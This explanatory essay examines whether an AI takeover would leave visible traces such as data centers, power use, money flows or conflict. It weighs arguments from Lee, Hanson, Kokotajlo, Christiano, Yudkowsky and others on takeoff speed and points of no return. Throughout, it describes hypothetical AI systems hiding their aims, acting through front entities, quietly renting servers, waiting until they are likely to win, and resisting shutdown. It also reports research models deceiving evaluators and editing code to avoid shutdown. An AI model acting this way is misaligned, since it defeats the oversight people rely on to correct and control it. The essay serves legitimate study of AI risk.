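# Would an AI takeover leave visible economic and physical traces?

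## The objection and the terms it depends on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the wishes of the people who built them. Some scenarios involve open war. In quieter ones, AI systems hide their aims while they gather computers, money and human helpers, and reveal themselves only once nobody can stop them.

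A common objection to quiet takeover scenarios is that they could not stay quiet. AI runs on chips, the chips sit in buildings, the buildings need electricity, and anyone who means to defeat an army needs factories and weapons. All of this costs money and takes up space, so neighbors, suppliers, tax offices or intelligence agencies would notice it. If the AI tried to seize what it needed instead, the victims would notice. Either way, there would be a trace, which here means any observable physical, financial or social sign that an AI is acquiring power. If the objection is right, governments can hold back their most expensive precautions until traces appear, but if it is wrong, those traces could appear too late or never.

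### How its holders put it

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has made the physical argument in detail. He was disputing a scenario in which AI systems earn money and then develop enough military equipment to overpower civilization. Lee granted the AI a trillion dollars and virtual labor equal to a million workers. If it tried to build large weapons factories, it would need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the plant was for. Workers would figure out what they were making, and somebody would report it. Building on a remote Pacific island would require ports and airports before construction could begin, and the US government would probably spot the deliveries. Small clandestine workshops around the world might make plenty of small arms, but Lee thought a global war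 also takes heavy equipment, which needs larger sites. He concluded that any non-state actor attempting this, superintelligent or not, would "get noticed and stopped" long before it threatened the world.

A participant in the same discussion answered the familiar comparison with the European conquest of North America by arguing that the Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they met, but brought cannons and muskets. A party that landed without modern tools would have needed decades to make any. Lee similarly argues that intelligence is useful, but a rogue AI would start with no physical resources of its own. A reply under a later Understanding AI article, apparently also Lee's, extends the argument from factories to information. Much of what an AI would need to know is in employees' heads, and if a stranger began asking people at one company oddly specific questions, the company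 would probably work out what was happening and tell its staff to stop talking.

The economist Robin Hanson puts less weight on factories than on the people who have a reason to watch AI. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he wrote that the organizations supplying AI monitor and test it closely, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment that AI causes. When an AI misbehaves, its owner and the owner's customers suffer most of the harm, so both have an incentive to watch. Rivals matter too, because the best AI in each area has competitors of similar ability and does not get far ahead of them. Hanson expected the worst failures to look like military coups, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad for the organization and usually harmless to the rest of the world. He accepted that AIs might deceive people when they could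 get away with it, but replied that people do this too, which is why organizations run tests in unusual situations and watch more closely when circumstances change fast.

The weak point in Hanson's account, which he identified himself, is what economists call agency rents, the gains a manager can take when distant owners cannot see what is going on. An AI doing work its owners cannot easily follow would have the same opportunity. Hanson said the economics literature does not support the idea that these rents grow with the gap in intelligence between agent and owner. That leaves open how well owners would see what the AI was doing in the first place.

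Hanson's argument also depends on the course of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compared a rogue AI to a rogue organization, which others can sue, stop dealing with, punish informally and shut out of political coalitions. He saw no reason why these checks should stop working, except in a "foom", a local explosion in which one small team's system outgrows the rest of the world within hours to months. In that case, he wrote, law, competition, norms and politics might fail to restrain it.

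*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply to a later post of Hanson's, challenged him on this. Hanson had written that the feared scenario requires monitoring to fail, either because the explosion happens too fast or because the system forms divergent intentions earlier and hides them from its owners. He thought both unlikely, and suggested that a transition lasting about a decade would give ordinary testing plenty of time. In the comments on the reply, a supporter of Hanson argued that superintelligence cannot explain why owners overlook an AI's early growth, because the AI becomes superintelligent only after that growth. Another commenter answered that owners could overlook it even without superintelligence, because developers at the time had no good measure of dangerous capabilities and nothing that would halt a training run automatically. The same commenter also addressed the point that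 businesses track revenue closely and would see customers leaving, replying that a misaligned AI had no reason to let revenue dip before its takeover had succeeded. Much of the dispute about owners depends on that last exchange, because the quiet scenario concerns an AI that avoids the early misbehavior that monitoring would catch.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from how organizations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they wrote that a system must perform reliably in minor matters long before anyone lets it make major decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Bad behavior would thus surface while the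 stakes were still low. Institutions also already place controls around important decisions, from financial checks to safety regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on this oversight and do not predict that anyone will see power lines or robot factories. They know that a deceptive system could pass the early tests, but they treat deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to help. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would make accomplices harder to recruit. Their argument is limited as a guide to takeover because they leave out military AI and reject fast takeoff at the outset.

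### Seeing a buildout, feeling a conflict

These arguments combine two separate claims about how people would find out.

According to the buildout branch, an AI cannot take over without a buildout and cannot carry one out unseen. A buildout is the creation of physical capacity such as data centers, power plants, factories and robots. Some people who take extinction scenarios seriously accept part of this. For example, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, and concedes that "hiding it could be difficult." It also expects the AI to build underground for secrecy and to use hacking abroad to delay discovery.

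How much an AI must build depends on how much human labor it has to replace. The most demanding case is self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could maintain and expand itself with no human labor. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and Lee about how soon robots could make this possible. Cotra explained that the AI systems would have to run the power plants, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. Cotra thinks an AI would need to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct. Taking control of a world in which people still do the work could require building much less.

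On the conflict branch, an AI that takes what it needs, or that people catch scheming, will meet opposition, and the struggle will do harm that people can feel even if they never saw a construction site. In Quillette, Hanson described a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes other people's assets and most humans might die. He thought such grabs were rare because the first one is hard to organize and might make it easier to carry out later ones against the people who started it. One reader of Understanding AI predicted that people who agree on nothing else would unite as soon as anyone suspected an AI of plotting. The hope on this branch is for a warning shot, a limited and visible AI failure early enough to learn from.

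Either branch can fail while the other holds. An AI that works through a front entity, meaning a person or company that acts in its own name on behalf of a hidden principal, might put up buildings without provoking anyone. One that subverts existing computer systems might do great harm without building anything. And if people hand AI systems their weapons and infrastructure, the AI needs no buildout of its own, and no fight until it turns on them. Lee accepts this last case. He told a reader that a hostile AI would mean trouble if people had already put AI in charge of everything, and concluded that they should keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. His objection therefore covers only an AI that must acquire power for itself.

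Both branches assume coupling, the claim that loss of control and visible effects (construction, money flows, harm) must happen at about the same time. If coupling is false, humans could lose control years before anything looked wrong.

### Existing, recognized, recognized in time

"People would notice" can mean three things of increasing strength:

- **Existence:** the takeover would leave traces somewhere in the world.
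- **Recognition:** somebody would see those traces for what they are, the work of an AI acquiring power.
- **Timely recognition:** somebody would do so while people could still prevent the takeover.

Each claim includes the one above it, so it can be no more probable. Existence is the easiest to defend, and most of Lee's details support it directly, since permits, payrolls and deliveries all leave records. Recognition also requires that a record reach someone who reads it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that tracing harm to a product is fairly straightforward when a car or an aircraft fails, but extremely hard with social media. Researchers still dispute which social ills the recommendation algorithms have caused, although the platforms operate in full view. In writing "noticed and stopped", Lee goes beyond all three claims by also assuming that whoever notices will act.

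Traces of a takeover can exist without anyone recognizing them in time. Suppose that an AI uses a front entity to order a mid-sized data center in January. The planning office files the application, the utility logs the new connection and the bank records the payments, so there are traces from the first month. They look like those of any other new data center, and nobody investigates. By October the AI has used the site to entrench itself in so many networks that people can no longer remove it. In December, two months too late, an auditor looking into unpaid taxes follows the chain of ownership and finds no human at the end of it.

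The example doesn't establish how likely such a course of events is. If the audit were moved to June, the example would support the objection.

### Kinds of trace and the units for them

The traces in these arguments fall into five kinds. Computing is the most basic, because an AI needs chips to run, and more chips to run more copies of itself or think longer. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an H100, a data center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. Newer chips count as several H100-equivalents each, so different kinds of chips can be added together.

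A megawatt is a million watts, about what 800 average American homes draw. An H100 uses up to 700 watts by itself, and about a kilowatt or somewhat more including its share of the server, network and cooling. Ten thousand H100-equivalents therefore draw roughly 10 megawatts, and a million draw about one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), the output of a large nuclear reactor. These figures apply to hardware of the H100's generation. More efficient chips do the same computing with less electricity, so a given number of H100-equivalents becomes easier to hide as hardware improves. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which the building has to shed.

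Lee's argument depends most on traces from robots and factories, including the mines, chip plants and transport that supply them. These can be measured by units produced, floor space and workers. Money leaves traces in bank transfers, company registers, tax filings and markets. It is relevant to all the other kinds of trace, because an AI that builds or rents anything must pay for it or steal it. Conflict covers sabotage, cyberattacks, coercion and open violence, and is measured in deaths and economic losses. Computing, power, factories and money belong mainly to the buildout branch, although large-scale theft would also start a conflict.

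### The steps of the judgement

Judging the objection starts with the point of no return, the date after which people can do little to prevent a takeover, whether or not anything has visibly happened. The next question is coupling, or whether gradual progress in AI would make the loss of control gradual and visible too. The next step is to separate what an AI would have to build from what it could rent, steal or borrow. For the things it must build, the natural starting point is a data center of a given size and how outsiders could detect it. Money needs a separate search because funds can move without any construction. A detected sign must also stand out from its base rate, which is how common the sign is when nothing is wrong, or it will be lost among false alarms. Attribution, which means establishing who or what is behind an observed action, follows. Secret human projects that investigators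 eventually uncovered provide a check on the estimates because they show how long concealment has lasted. The conflict branch requires a separate judgement about whether harm would come early enough, and on a small enough scale, to serve as a warning. The last step combines these estimates with the chance that someone who recognized the danger in time would act on it.

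## Choosing the date by which traces would have to appear

To judge the objection, we first have to settle when people would lose their last good chance to stop the AI, because traces would have to be noticed by then. Suppose an AI openly takes control in 2038 and an inspector finds its unlicensed data center in 2035. The discovery comes three years before the open takeover, but two years too late if the last good chance to stop the AI was in 2033. People who agree on every fact about data centers and factories can therefore still disagree about the objection if they choose different deadlines.

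### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued on the forum LessWrong for an early date. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) told people who planned their careers around the arrival of powerful AI that the day that mattered was the one on which "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. These readers usually pictured takeover as the day when AIs held firm political control and ordered humans about. Kokotajlo's date might come years before AI transformed economic growth, or before anyone deployed a superhuman system.

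Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a developer has an unreleased superhuman AI agent. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), and rivals will soon have their own. There is no time to convince the rivals of the danger, so they will release theirs, and the only defense will be another unaligned system. The conquest might still take years. In another, weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy while their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AIs out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but its persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

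For support he quoted Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who was explaining on a podcast his estimate of the chance that humanity would lose its long-term potential this century. Ord said one should focus on the time when people can still act more than on when the disaster happens. In the full interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), Ord gave the example of an asteroid. The critical time is the last moment when people could launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food. By Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens then, although nobody dies until later.

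The asteroid is a clearer case than any of Kokotajlo's, because physics determines how late the rocket can leave, while his examples depend on predictions about people. In the one about narrow AIs in the economy, a government could still order the systems off, but he counts the situation as lost because he expects the opposition to win. If investigators found traces proving that an AI had been secretly buying weapons, that opposition could collapse within a week. The example therefore assumes that no such discovery will be made, which is what the objection disputes. The example of the unreleased agent is stronger, since a system inside one laboratory may have built nothing for outsiders to see. In the persuasion example, traces might be plentiful, but people would refuse to believe them.

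Kokotajlo's "we" also needs widening, because a small community of safety researchers can lose its influence while governments keep theirs. For the objection, "we" should include everyone who could act on a trace, such as officials, companies and voters.

### What the date depends on

Climate scientists have a stricter definition of a point of no return. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated the latest year the world could start cutting emissions and still stay under a temperature limit in 2100 with a chosen probability. For a 67 percent chance of staying below 2 degrees of warming, with the renewable share of energy rising by 2 percentage points a year, that year was 2035. If the share could rise by 5 points a year, the deadline was later, in 2045. Accepting only a 5 percent risk of overshooting made it earlier, in 2022. The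 physics was the same in each case, so the 23-year range came from the assumed speed of the energy transition and the accepted risk.

The definition also applies to AI. A judge has to state the outcome to avoid, the largest risk *r* worth accepting, and the responses that people could carry out. The point of no return *T* is the latest date at which starting the best of those responses would keep the risk of takeover at or below *r*. If people need a time *d* to recognize a trace and agree on a response, the trace must appear by *T* − *d*. If *T* is the end of 2033 and *d* is 18 months, the deadline is the middle of 2032.

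*T* depends on which responses count. Counting only a laboratory's power to switch off its own model gives an earlier *T* than also counting a government's power to close every large data center in the country. Aengenheyster and colleagues calculated their dates from dozens of climate simulations. Nobody has a comparably tested model of AI takeover, so here *T* is a judgement supported by argument.

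### Four candidate dates

Kokotajlo uses the date when people lose most of their influence over the outcome. This date fits the purpose best because acting on a trace after it would do little good, but nothing observable has to happen on that day. By then there would probably be lobbying records, test results inside the laboratories, and public figures on how widely businesses use AI. There might be no secret construction, particularly if people had handed over power voluntarily.

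**An AI could survive attempts to shut it down.** Shutdown is the simplest response, and the ability to resist it is easier to test than political influence. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), written by Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven M. Kelly for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, includes a similar boundary in a five-level warning system. At level 0 there are no indications of loss of control, at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in working products or several research findings that agree. Verma explained in *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), an IST interview about the report, that level 3 is serious but reversible. At level 4 the ability to change course may start to break down, and the system may already be working against its safety mechanisms.

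Tkeshelashvili said in the same interview that models in research settings had already deceived evaluators and modified code to avoid shutdown. These early signs are evidence of how models tend to behave, not of an AI acquiring power. By the time an AI could survive shutdown, the most likely traces would be copies running where they should not be, unexplained server rentals and the payments for them. If the AI rented only a few servers, these traces would be much fainter than those a building leaves.

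An AI can also survive outside human control without having taken over. Gruetzemacher (2026) has proposed a plan for containing and neutralizing AI systems that have already escaped it, which would be pointless if escape guaranteed takeover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain at possibly great cost, from "strict" loss, which is permanent. An AI hiding on hardware run by people also depends on them to keep it running.

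**An AI could win an open conflict.** After this date, people could know everything about the AI's plans and still lose, so it is the latest deadline anyone can reasonably defend. The date could also pass unnoticed. Stix and colleagues use the term "suspended" loss of control for cases such as an AI accumulating resources when no disaster has yet occurred, and they think people plausibly would not know whether they were in such a state, or why.

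The objection is strongest at this date if the AI needs its own weapons and factories, and much weaker in the case Lee conceded, where people supply them. Stix and colleagues write that an AI could reach a position to cause a loss of control either by obtaining access itself or because humans grant it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that removing AI from the armed forces would eventually endanger a country's security, so governments would feel forced to keep it. If humans grant the access, the traces are defense budgets and procurement contracts, which look like ordinary rearmament.

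The date when an AI openly seizes control is attractive to forecasters because everyone could agree on when it happened. Every trace that the takeover required would exist by then, but too late to be of any use.

These dates could come in a different order from the one given here. An AI could survive on hijacked computers years before it threatened anyone, when governments still had most of their influence. In Kokotajlo's first example, people lose their influence while the developer can still cut the power to the dangerous system.

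*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates the gap between the last chance to act and human extinction. It has two endings and is presented as one of many possible futures. According to Knowt's *AI 2027* notes, a summary on a study site, researchers detect deception by an AI called Agent-4 in September 2027. A newspaper leak and congressional subpoenas follow in October, and a committee then votes on whether to pause. The vote is 6–4 in both endings. Humans keep control if the committee pauses. If it continues, Agent-4 aligns its successor to itself, and humanity dies in 2030 after the release of a biological weapon. The vote is therefore the last decision that clearly matters, and it comes more than two years before the extinction. The committee's evidence consists of test results and a leak, and does not depend on robot factories. The scenario is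 fiction and cannot show how likely any of this is, but in the extinction ending people recognize the danger in time and decide badly.

### Dating it too late and too early

Judges who date the takeover by its final event, such as extinction, give too much weight to the objection that people would see it coming. Even if extinction required robots on the scale of the whole world economy, an AI that had already won could build them in the open because nobody could stop it. The number of robots needed is therefore weak evidence about what would exist when people lost the ability to prevent a takeover. For each predicted trace, the judge should ask whether the AI would need it before people lost that ability or only afterward.

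The opposite mistake is to define the point of no return so loosely that it has already passed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they care about, such as the food supply, even if no AI gains any control. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. This suits their aim of working out how people can keep what they value, and they stress that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. If someone drops that qualification and uses the definition to set a deadline, the deadline has already passed and any future trace would come too late. Someone could go further and date the loss to Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical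 computer in 1837. Kokotajlo has ruled this out for his own version by measuring the loss against the influence people have now.

Using the "state of vulnerability" that Stix and colleagues describe as the deadline would cause similar trouble. Society can be in this state if an AI could acquire enough access to cause a disaster, even if it has acquired none so far, and they say they do not know when society will enter it. A defender of quiet takeover could therefore explain any absence of traces by saying that the threshold was crossed earlier. Stix and colleagues do not treat the state as final, and they recommend testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep disaster from following. They are pessimistic about the long run because they argue that some malfunction will eventually occur during a system's service life, but they give no probability for this.

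A judge is less likely to make either mistake if they commit to a date before looking at the evidence about traces, and name a response that would work shortly before that date and fail shortly after it. If the response is political, the judge should also say whether a shocking discovery would make it workable again. For most scenarios, the right date is when people lose their influence, including governments' emergency powers, and the latest reasonable date is when a military victory becomes possible.

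### When control drains away over years

Kokotajlo ended his post by conceding that influence might be lost gradually over several years rather than on one day, and that this might already be happening. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that such a loss could happen without any AI coordinating a grab for power. Once AI displaces people, rulers and companies have less reason to serve them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, depends less on its citizens. Each decision to delegate to AI saves time or money, so no single one need look like a surrender.

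*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places a threshold within such a decline at the point where institutions can no longer rebuild lost human expertise by normal means, because rebuilding it would mean competing with AI systems that already do the work better. It gives no date, because the threshold moves with the speed of AI progress and how much is delegated to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the small losses of control before they had ceded authority, and suggests using time-series forecasting methods to infer the decline earlier.

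*Dynamical models of ai governability* (2026) is an attempt by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, to model one version of the process numerically. It divides the AI labor that builds new AI into cooperative labor, which helps people oversee the next generation, and uncooperative labor, which makes the next generation harder to oversee. In the median failing run, the rate of uncooperative behavior passes 20 percent about 1.4 years after AI labor has doubled the pace that human developers could manage alone. In the fastest failures, it takes about five months. There is no single moment of handover, so the date depends on where the danger line is drawn. EleutherAI sets it at 10 percent and calls that choice somewhat arbitrary. The paper also warns against reading the model as a forecast of one likely path. Still, the five-month runs show that a loss of control can be smooth and leave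 very little time to respond.

If there is no single date, the judge can ask how much people could still achieve when a trace appears. Suppose, for illustration, that the best available response would have an 80 percent chance of preventing a takeover if it began in 2030, and that this chance falls by 10 percentage points with each year of delay. If one trace leads to action in 2032 and another to action in 2036, the chances are 60 percent and 20 percent. With a single deadline in 2034, the judge would have counted the first trace as a complete success and disregarded the second.

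The chance of preventing a takeover need not fall steadily. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the decline worse but omit feedback that would slow it. These accounts describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible given how people have interpreted, resisted and redirected earlier technologies. If he is right, a backlash could restore influence that had seemed lost, and the estimated point of no return would turn out to be too early. His argument makes opposition likely but doesn't show that it would succeed. He also expects sudden jumps, so the chance of preventing a takeover could instead collapse within a year.

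## Testing whether gradual AI progress means a gradual, visible shift of control

There is a serious case that AI takeoff will be continuous, but it does not follow that a loss of control would be visible. Someone who expects traces to appear in time can argue that technologies usually improve in small steps, so weaker AI systems will come before any that could defeat humanity. On this argument, the weaker systems will already have changed the economy and taken over some decisions, so people will see control slip away gradually.

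### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made that defense in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes much of the post alongside replies from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability very fast. The transcript ends with a debate between the two.

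Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That system would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Its predecessor would have had a somewhat smaller effect, and so on back to the present. World economic growth should therefore pass through 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output currently takes about 24 years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one means 100 percent. If he is right, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed, and everyone will probably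 be alarmed already.

Christiano supports the step from "slightly worse" to "almost as transformative" with an economic argument. If a developer could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world, and earn enormous profits in the meantime. One objection is that a small biological difference separates humans, who build nuclear plants, from chimpanzees, who do not. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would find such improvements early. The history of technology gives him some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds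 that large jumps in an ongoing curve of progress appear to be rare, though it also examines why artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, might be an exception.

A takeoff that passes Christiano's test could still be very quick. In the 2021 debate he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. A LessWrong post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how little notice the four-year doubling might give. In its example, AI can replace human labor perfectly and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI's contribution raises total output by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent, which is enough for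 a doubling when combined with ordinary growth in human output. This passes the test, but an economist would have seen little unusual in the first of those years and might have attributed the second to a strong recovery.

Christiano was uncertain about his forecast and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute.

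### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had misdescribed his opponents. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, economic growth stays at about 5 percent a year, never reaching 3,000 percent, until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He accepts that people could always find gradually improving precursors in hindsight, but he denies that small changes in design must have small effects.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists assembled in a squash court at the University of Chicago. He writes that a pile almost able to sustain a chain reaction did exist, but only an hour before the working reactor. Whether a pile can sustain a reaction depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for every neutron in the generation before. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001. If both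 reactions start with 1,000 neutrons, the first has about 370 left after 1,000 generations and practically none after 10,000. The second has about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000. He expects AI systems that improve AI systems to show a similar threshold.

Second, Yudkowsky says that before there is an AI that can fully conceal its actions from its operators, there will be one that can conceal 95 percent of what those actions mean, though perhaps only two hours earlier. He says this weaker AI will not act, because it does not want to get caught. It therefore has a reason not to show people the smaller version of the danger that Christiano's reasoning suggests they should see first. Hiding the danger this way requires the AI to judge its own abilities correctly and wait patiently. Christiano thinks most plausible ways for an AI to corrupt the sensors people rely on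 would pass through intermediate stages, with hints that a weaker AI could recognize and report.

Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would show up in economic statistics, because regulators and large organizations adopt new technology slowly. He argued that a company with technology that could end the world could also build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before the authorities approved it. Christiano answered that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. He also rejected the idea that a powerful prototype would appear without precedent, arguing that if one system can improve itself explosively in a day, a system years earlier could have done so in a month.

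The reactor shows that continuous inputs can have sudden results, so gradual inputs do not guarantee gradual results. It is weak evidence that AI will behave this way, and Yudkowsky says of a similar sketch that he is only describing possibilities that nobody has ruled out. Astral Codex Ten found the comparison puzzling because AI research has nothing like neutron decay, so an AI that can reliably improve itself will keep improving, even if slowly. AI may also take over research piece by piece, so that the last human contribution is already tiny when it disappears. The blog reported that Metaculus forecasters gave Christiano's test a 69 percent chance of being met, down about 4 percent after the debate, and that respondents to a simple survey had also moved toward Yudkowsky's view.

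Experience so far does not settle whether gradual AI progress would mean a gradual, visible shift of control. In 2021 Christiano expected trillions of dollars to flow into AI and AI hardware before the end of the transition, and Yudkowsky said this sounded almost ruled out on his model. The AI construction boom since then has brought investment closer to what Christiano expected. But as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, steady growth that ends in sudden death looks the same beforehand as steady growth that continues forever.

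### A smooth rise in strength and a sharp rise in the chance of winning

A threshold can matter even without a chain reaction. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's chance of winning a contest against the people trying to stop it is *r*^10/(*r*^10 + 1), where *r* is the ratio of its strength to theirs. When *r* is 0.9, *r*^10 is about 0.35 and the chance is 0.35/1.35, or 26 percent. When *r* is 1.1, *r*^10 is about 2.59 and the chance is 2.59/3.59, or 72 percent.

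| Ratio of strengths *r* | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 72% |
| 1.2 | 86% |
| 1.3 | 93% |

The exponent, here 10, determines how much a small advantage affects the outcome. With an exponent of 1, the same change from 0.9 to 1.1 would raise the chance only from 47 to 52 percent. Nobody has measured the exponent for a struggle between AI and humanity, and it probably differs between hacking, politics and war.

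Both curves are continuous, so the example has no jump that a critic of Yudkowsky could object to. The chance rises from 10 percent to 90 percent when *r* grows by about 55 percent. That growth takes more than four and a half years if *r* rises by 10 percent a year, and under eight months if it doubles every year.

The example also shows why the signs might be hard to read. Suppose that analysts can estimate *r* only to within 10 percent and that the true value is 1. Their estimates could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, so they could not tell whether the AI would probably lose a contest or probably win it. The AI has a reason to stay quiet while its chance of winning is 26 percent, and it may choose to wait until that chance is well above 72 percent.

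Whether outsiders can follow *r* depends on the source of the AI's strength. If the AI relies on robots and weapons, *r* cannot rise without a buildout. But an AI that relies on hacking, planning or persuasion can grow stronger inside a laboratory, and outsiders may learn of it only when the contest begins.

### Losing control without a recognized failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) assumes broad use of AI and several years of rapid progress. It describes a possible loss of control that does not rely on a sudden catastrophe but that people would still struggle to recognize.

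In the first half of the story, AI becomes far better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. An automated police force reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has affected the world. For a while people notice such problems and correct the targets, but later the system becomes too complex for humans to repair by reasoning about it. Many people sense vaguely that something has gone wrong, yet incomes really are rising, and intellectuals disagree about whether the AI systems' goals are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that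 things have gone off the rails."

The second half of Christiano's account concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. At first they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. They stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thinks this would probably cause a great deal of obvious destruction, but that the same result could come without an overt catastrophe. As armies and government offices automate, their leaders keep formal authority over machinery they no longer understand. A military commander might then give an order and find it ignored, and the attempt to respond could run into the same problem.

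On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why such changes would eventually be impossible for people to undo. People would depend on a collective system much more powerful than themselves, with no alternative. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would also oppose going back, and by then most of these "people" would be AIs.

In the comments on the 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording made readers think the scenario involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that AI would take over by force, perhaps about a year after things went wrong. He had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still do something then. He conceded that this period might look quite brief to an onlooker, and that if a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, exists in 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and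 2049. Shulman thought the intermediate state was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything else. If Shulman is right, a long unnoticed decline is less likely than Christiano's story suggests, but people still might not get a clear warning, because the decline could be short and hard to interpret.

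In this scenario, the objection is reasonably strong on whether traces would exist, since automated companies, police forces and armies would be in plain sight and there would be scandals. It is much weaker on whether people would recognize them as signs of lost control, because the same facts would also fit a prosperous society with badly run institutions. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the scenario is not his forecast of the most likely outcome. Other readers criticized it as vague, and Richard Ngo lowered his confidence in it because it did not explain whether the AI systems would need control of the military, or how well they would have to cooperate. Even so, it comes from the leading defender of a continuous takeoff, so the claim that takeoff will be continuous is clearly separate from the claim that a loss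 of control would be visible.

### Growth and the point of no return have separate delays

A further objection concerns the use of economic growth as a warning. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, treats faster growth and the point of no return as two effects of AI capability, each with its own delay. (GDP, gross domestic product, is the usual measure of an economy's output.)

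In his argument, the world economy speeds up after AI gains the abilities that drive growth and those abilities have had time to spread. The point of no return arrives after AI gains the abilities that bring it about and those have had time to take effect. Faster growth serves as a warning only if it starts early enough before the point of no return for people to react. Continuous AI progress doesn't determine which abilities come first or how long either delay lasts.

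Suppose AI able to transform the economy exists in 2030, but factories, regulation and established competitors delay its effect on growth until 2035. AI able to neutralize its political opposition arrives in 2032 and takes a year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2033, two years before growth speeds up, even though the economically useful AI was invented first. If neutralizing the opposition took six years instead of one, faster growth would give three years of warning.

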